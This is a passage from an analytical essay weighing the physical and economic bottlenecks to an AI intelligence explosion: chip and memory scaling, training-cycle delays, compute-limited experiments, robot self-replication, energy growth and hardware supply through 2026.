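5. Each further step in AI performance takes exponentially more resources. Better chips used to absorb that cost, and without them there are "maybe one, maybe two more years" of scaling left.

Dettmers adds that a superintelligent machine couldn't keep the trend going. He argues that it would not speed up the development, manufacture and testing of new memory, and that it would find little to improve in the Transformer, which he considers close to the physical optimum.

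Computation slows down when data has to travel further. A processor keeps a little data in a small memory beside its calculating circuits and more in larger memories further away. These use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals have further to travel. On a flat chip, a memory with four times the capacity is twice as wide, so signals travel about twice as far. In a bare wire, the delay grows with the square of the length because resistance and capacitance both increase. Engineers place amplifiers along the wire to make the delay roughly proportional to length, but this uses some extra power.

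In 2023, Asterisk forecast how much slow memory would limit AI training, and we can now check its numbers. Over twenty years, the operations per second of leading chips had grown 90,000-fold, but the rate at which standard memory delivered data had grown only thirtyfold. If chips calculate only 60 percent of the time during a six-month training run, they spend about two and a half months waiting for data. Asterisk calculated that, to keep this wait from more than doubling, the computing power used in training could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, which would put the arrival of GPT-5 in 2040.

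OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August 2025. The name proves little, but Asterisk's limit on computing growth was clearly too low. The power used to train leading models has been doubling every year, and chips have been getting about 40 percent more efficient each year, so training compute has grown nearly threefold a year. At that rate, all the growth the forecast allowed through 2030 would take little more than a year. The forecast assumed that memory would keep improving at its old rate, but AI chips use stacked memory, which has many more connections. Asterisk had considered stacked memory but doubted that it could develop much further, because it tended to overheat and cost forty times as much per gigabyte, a price AI companies turned out to be willing to pay.

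Dettmers could reply that stacked memory is one of the features that designers can add only once. His claim about prices is easier to test. By Epoch AI's figures, NVIDIA's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, delivers 37 times as much computing power per dollar as its P100 of 2016. Computing power per dollar rose about tenfold in the four years from the P100 to the A100, introduced in 2020, but only 3.7-fold in the five years from the A100 to the GB300. So progress slowed, but it did not stop in 2018.

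Performance per dollar across all chips sold has kept rising, by about 49 percent a year since 2023. It was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as a new generation of NVIDIA chips came into wide use. An observer in early 2024 could easily have mistaken the flat stretch for the end of progress. Some of the growth may also reflect purchases of Google's and Amazon's own chips, which look cheap because these companies don't pay NVIDIA's profit margin.

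These figures don't resolve Dettmers's point about memory, because Epoch AI uses the peak performance listed by the manufacturer, and a chip performs far below its peak while it waits for data. Ho and colleagues offer better evidence against him. They estimate that present technology could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's H100. Their estimate includes the energy used by wires, which is much of the energy needed to move data. It does not show that anyone will achieve such a gain soon.

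### The reply from unused capacity

Dan Fu, an AI researcher at the University of California, San Diego, and the company Together AI, answered Dettmers within days. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that the industry wastes most of the computing power it already has. Leading training runs often achieve only about 20 percent of their chips' peak performance, and chips that answer users' questions often achieve less than 10 percent. He also points out that the models available at the end of 2025 had been trained on older chips, so they did not show what the newest chips could do.

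The waste is real, but the gain from eliminating it is limited. Raising use from 20 percent to 100 percent would make training five times as efficient, a gain of 0.7 orders of magnitude. Total computing power bought has been growing nearly fourfold a year, so a fivefold gain equals about fourteen months of growth. Like the gains on Dettmers's list, it can happen only once. Fu has shown that AI companies could keep going for longer than Dettmers allows, but not that they could do so indefinitely.

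His point about older chips can also be used against him. If models lag behind hardware, they could keep improving for a year or more after hardware stalls. Good model results in 2026 would then be weak evidence that chips are still getting better.

The two men debated their essays in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). They agreed on much, including that AI's effects depend on how people use it and that AI agents were already valuable for programming. They disagreed about whether computing can produce another large increase in AI's ability.

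Dettmers's deadline falls between December 2026 and December 2027, so it has not yet passed. Neither METR's time horizons nor Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities showed any sign of a plateau in early 2026.

### The shortest possible cycle

Even if chips continue to improve, each round of improvement takes time. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, although developers can adjust an existing model much faster. It also estimates that factories can start making a new chip design within weeks but need about a year to produce as many chips as are already in use, and that new chip factories take several years to build.

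If each improvement must be complete before the next can begin, the maximum rate of growth depends on how long each improvement takes and how large it is. The table assumes that a factory takes four years.

| What each generation has to wait for | Time per generation | Hundredfold gain at 10% per generation | Hundredfold gain at 100% per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 3 months | 12 years | 21 months |
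| Making a new stock of chips | 1 year | 49 years | 7 years |
| Building new chip factories | 4 years | 196 years | 28 years |

These delays rule out an explosion within days, unless AI can improve without a full training run. They don't rule out the explosion that Chalmers describes, which may take decades. If each generation were twice as good as the last, progress would be fast enough for his explosion even if each generation had to wait for new factories. If each were 10 percent better, only software improvements would comfortably be fast enough.

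The delays may also shrink. If better software makes training ten times as efficient, a company that now takes three months to train a model can train an equally good one in nine days, or a much better one in three months. Forethought expects developers to concentrate on whatever has the shortest delay, and then to look for ways to shorten the other delays.

Forethought's researchers have put the maximum pace of AI progress at about 100 times the recent pace. At that maximum, a three-month training run would span 25 years' worth of progress. With effective compute growing tenfold in each of those years, one generation of AI would have to increase it by 25 orders of magnitude, about twice as many as Forethought estimates software improvements could provide in total. Progress can be that fast only if training runs shrink to days or hours, or if most improvement happens without them.

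Ordinary breakdowns also disrupt very large training runs. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who supported one such run at Microsoft, describes the work as painful in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026). One reason he gives is that companies were so eager for the newest chips that they used practically the first ones off the production line, before anyone had tested them properly. An AI might handle such failures better than people do, but it would still have to wait for replacements.

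Signal delay is the only constraint in this group that a law of physics fixes exactly, and it has hardly any effect. If a training run makes a million updates, one after another, and each requires a signal to travel halfway round the Earth and back, the delay at the speed of light is 0.13 seconds per update, or about a day and a half in total. If a model sends signals across ten metres of machinery a hundred times for each word it produces, the speed of light would limit it to 300,000 words a second, roughly 100,000 times the speed of human speech. Real networks are much slower than light, but engineers can improve them.

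### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would not have to wait for new factories or power stations. It would still need computing power for experiments, because researchers usually have to test an idea on a computer to find out whether it works. If AI suddenly supplied millions of researchers but no extra chips, the researchers might have to wait for computing time.

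Economists describe this kind of situation with a formula for output Y that depends on two inputs, here research labour L and computing power C:

Y = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

All three quantities equal 1 at the start, and a is the weight given to labour. The number ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, both are indispensable, and with C fixed at 1, output can never rise above (1 − a)^(1/ρ), however many researchers there are. With equal weights (a = ½), the limits are as follows:

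| ρ | Greatest speed-up from unlimited researchers |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| 0 or higher | No limit |

Davidson and Houlden's simulation belongs in the last row, because it assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of computing. Research could become at most four times as fast if ρ is −0.5, which would end an explosion very early, but a thousand times as fast if ρ is −0.1. Small differences in ρ therefore lead to very different forecasts, and nobody has observed a research field in which labour multiplied a thousandfold while equipment stayed the same.

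The formula also leaves out the effect of better software, which reduces the computing that each experiment needs and so lets the same chips run more experiments. If efficiency doubles, C effectively doubles, and the limit rises with it. This supports the proponents' case, provided that small experiments are good enough.

Small experiments sometimes understate how much an improvement will help at large scale. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design was about four times as large in big training runs as in small ones, so researchers who could run only small tests would have greatly undervalued it. If many improvements behave like this, progress requires experiments at full scale, and a fixed stock of chips can run only a limited number of those at once.

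Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) draws on experience of carrying out and reading empirical studies. It argues that AI would plausibly improve very quickly once it had automated AI research, or at least that the bottlenecks don't clearly look strong enough to prevent this. That leaves the burden of proof roughly unchanged, because neither sceptics nor proponents can assume they know whether the need for experiments will stop an explosion in software.

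### Machines that build machines

If software progress stalls, AI might still improve by designing better chips and then by building more of them. Forethought estimates how likely progress is to accelerate by each route, setting aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

| What AI has automated | Chance that progress accelerates | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | About 50% | Months |
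| Software and chip research | About 75% | About a year |
| Software and chip research, and chip production | About 90% | Years |

The slowest route, in which robots build more robots, has the best chance of accelerating. Forethought argues that if robots can build everything needed to make more robots, twice as many robots will build twice as many in the same time. Their numbers then grow exponentially even if technology doesn't improve, and a slight improvement makes the growth accelerate. Software progress isn't guaranteed to grow this way, because twice as many researchers may not find twice as many ideas. The percentages are only informed guesses, but this difference seems real, at least until raw materials or energy run short.

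Existing factories give a rough idea of how quickly a stock of machines could double. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about $2.6 trillion of value with about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. If all of that value took the form of new buildings and equipment, and robots did all the work, the stock would double in about two years. Existing factories could not simply switch to making other factories, which would slow the doubling, but AI might speed it up by running them far more efficiently than people do.

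Much faster doubling is physically possible. Epoch AI points out that fruit fly populations can double in days, but considers this weak evidence about machines. It also cites Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in weeks. Differences in doubling time greatly affect how long it would take to reach the limits of the Earth's energy supply, which Forethought puts at 3,000 times present use.

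| Energy supply doubles every | Time to grow 3,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 30 years (2.3% a year) | 350 years |
| 2 years | 23 years |
| 1 year | 12 years |
| 1 month | 1 year |

AI can grow only as fast as the slowest essential part of the system it depends on, so chip production would have to keep up with the power supply. A power system that doubles every month is of little use to AI if the factories that make chips double every four years. Those factories depend on some of the most complicated equipment in the world.

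Epoch AI says that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how hard it would be for AI to develop particular technologies. It proposes choosing one technology, stating exactly what AI can do, and estimating how long AI would need to develop it. Its model is the kind of calculation Konstantin Tsiolkovsky made in 1903, when he showed that liquid-fuel rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. Physics can often show that something is possible long before anyone can predict when it will happen. Tsiolkovsky was right, but no rocket reached space until 41 years later, and his equation could not have predicted the date.

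### Supply limits and the record to 2026

Shortages have already affected AI without visibly slowing it. A large model works best when it fits into the shared memory of one closely connected group of chips. Nesov explains in an online forum that NVIDIA's older eight-chip systems had 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of such memory, while its newer racks have 14 to 20. Too few of the newer racks were running to serve many users, so he expected OpenAI to keep the relatively small GPT-5 as its main model until OpenAI and Microsoft had installed enough racks, in mid to late 2026.

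OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which fits Nesov's timing, although it does not appear to have published the model's size. If he is right, the speed at which suppliers could build and install racks limited the size of a leading company's models for about a year. Companies with other chips were less affected, because Google's systems already had 8 terabytes and Amazon's had 6.

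Electricity is likely to become a tighter constraint than server racks, since by Forethought's figures AI's power use can keep doubling every year for only about seven years. If present trends continue, limits on spending and electricity would both take effect in the early 2030s.

Steady progress until then would be consistent with both views. Dettmers says that linear gains need exponentially growing resources, so he would predict an index that rises in a straight line while companies buy 40 times as much computing power. Proponents would predict the same, because people still direct most AI research and the feedback they expect has barely started. Their predictions would differ only once one of these conditions changed. If spending on chips levelled off and AI kept improving at the same rate, Dettmers would be wrong about resources. If AI took over most of the research and progress did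 not speed up, the proponents would have to explain which bottleneck they had missed.
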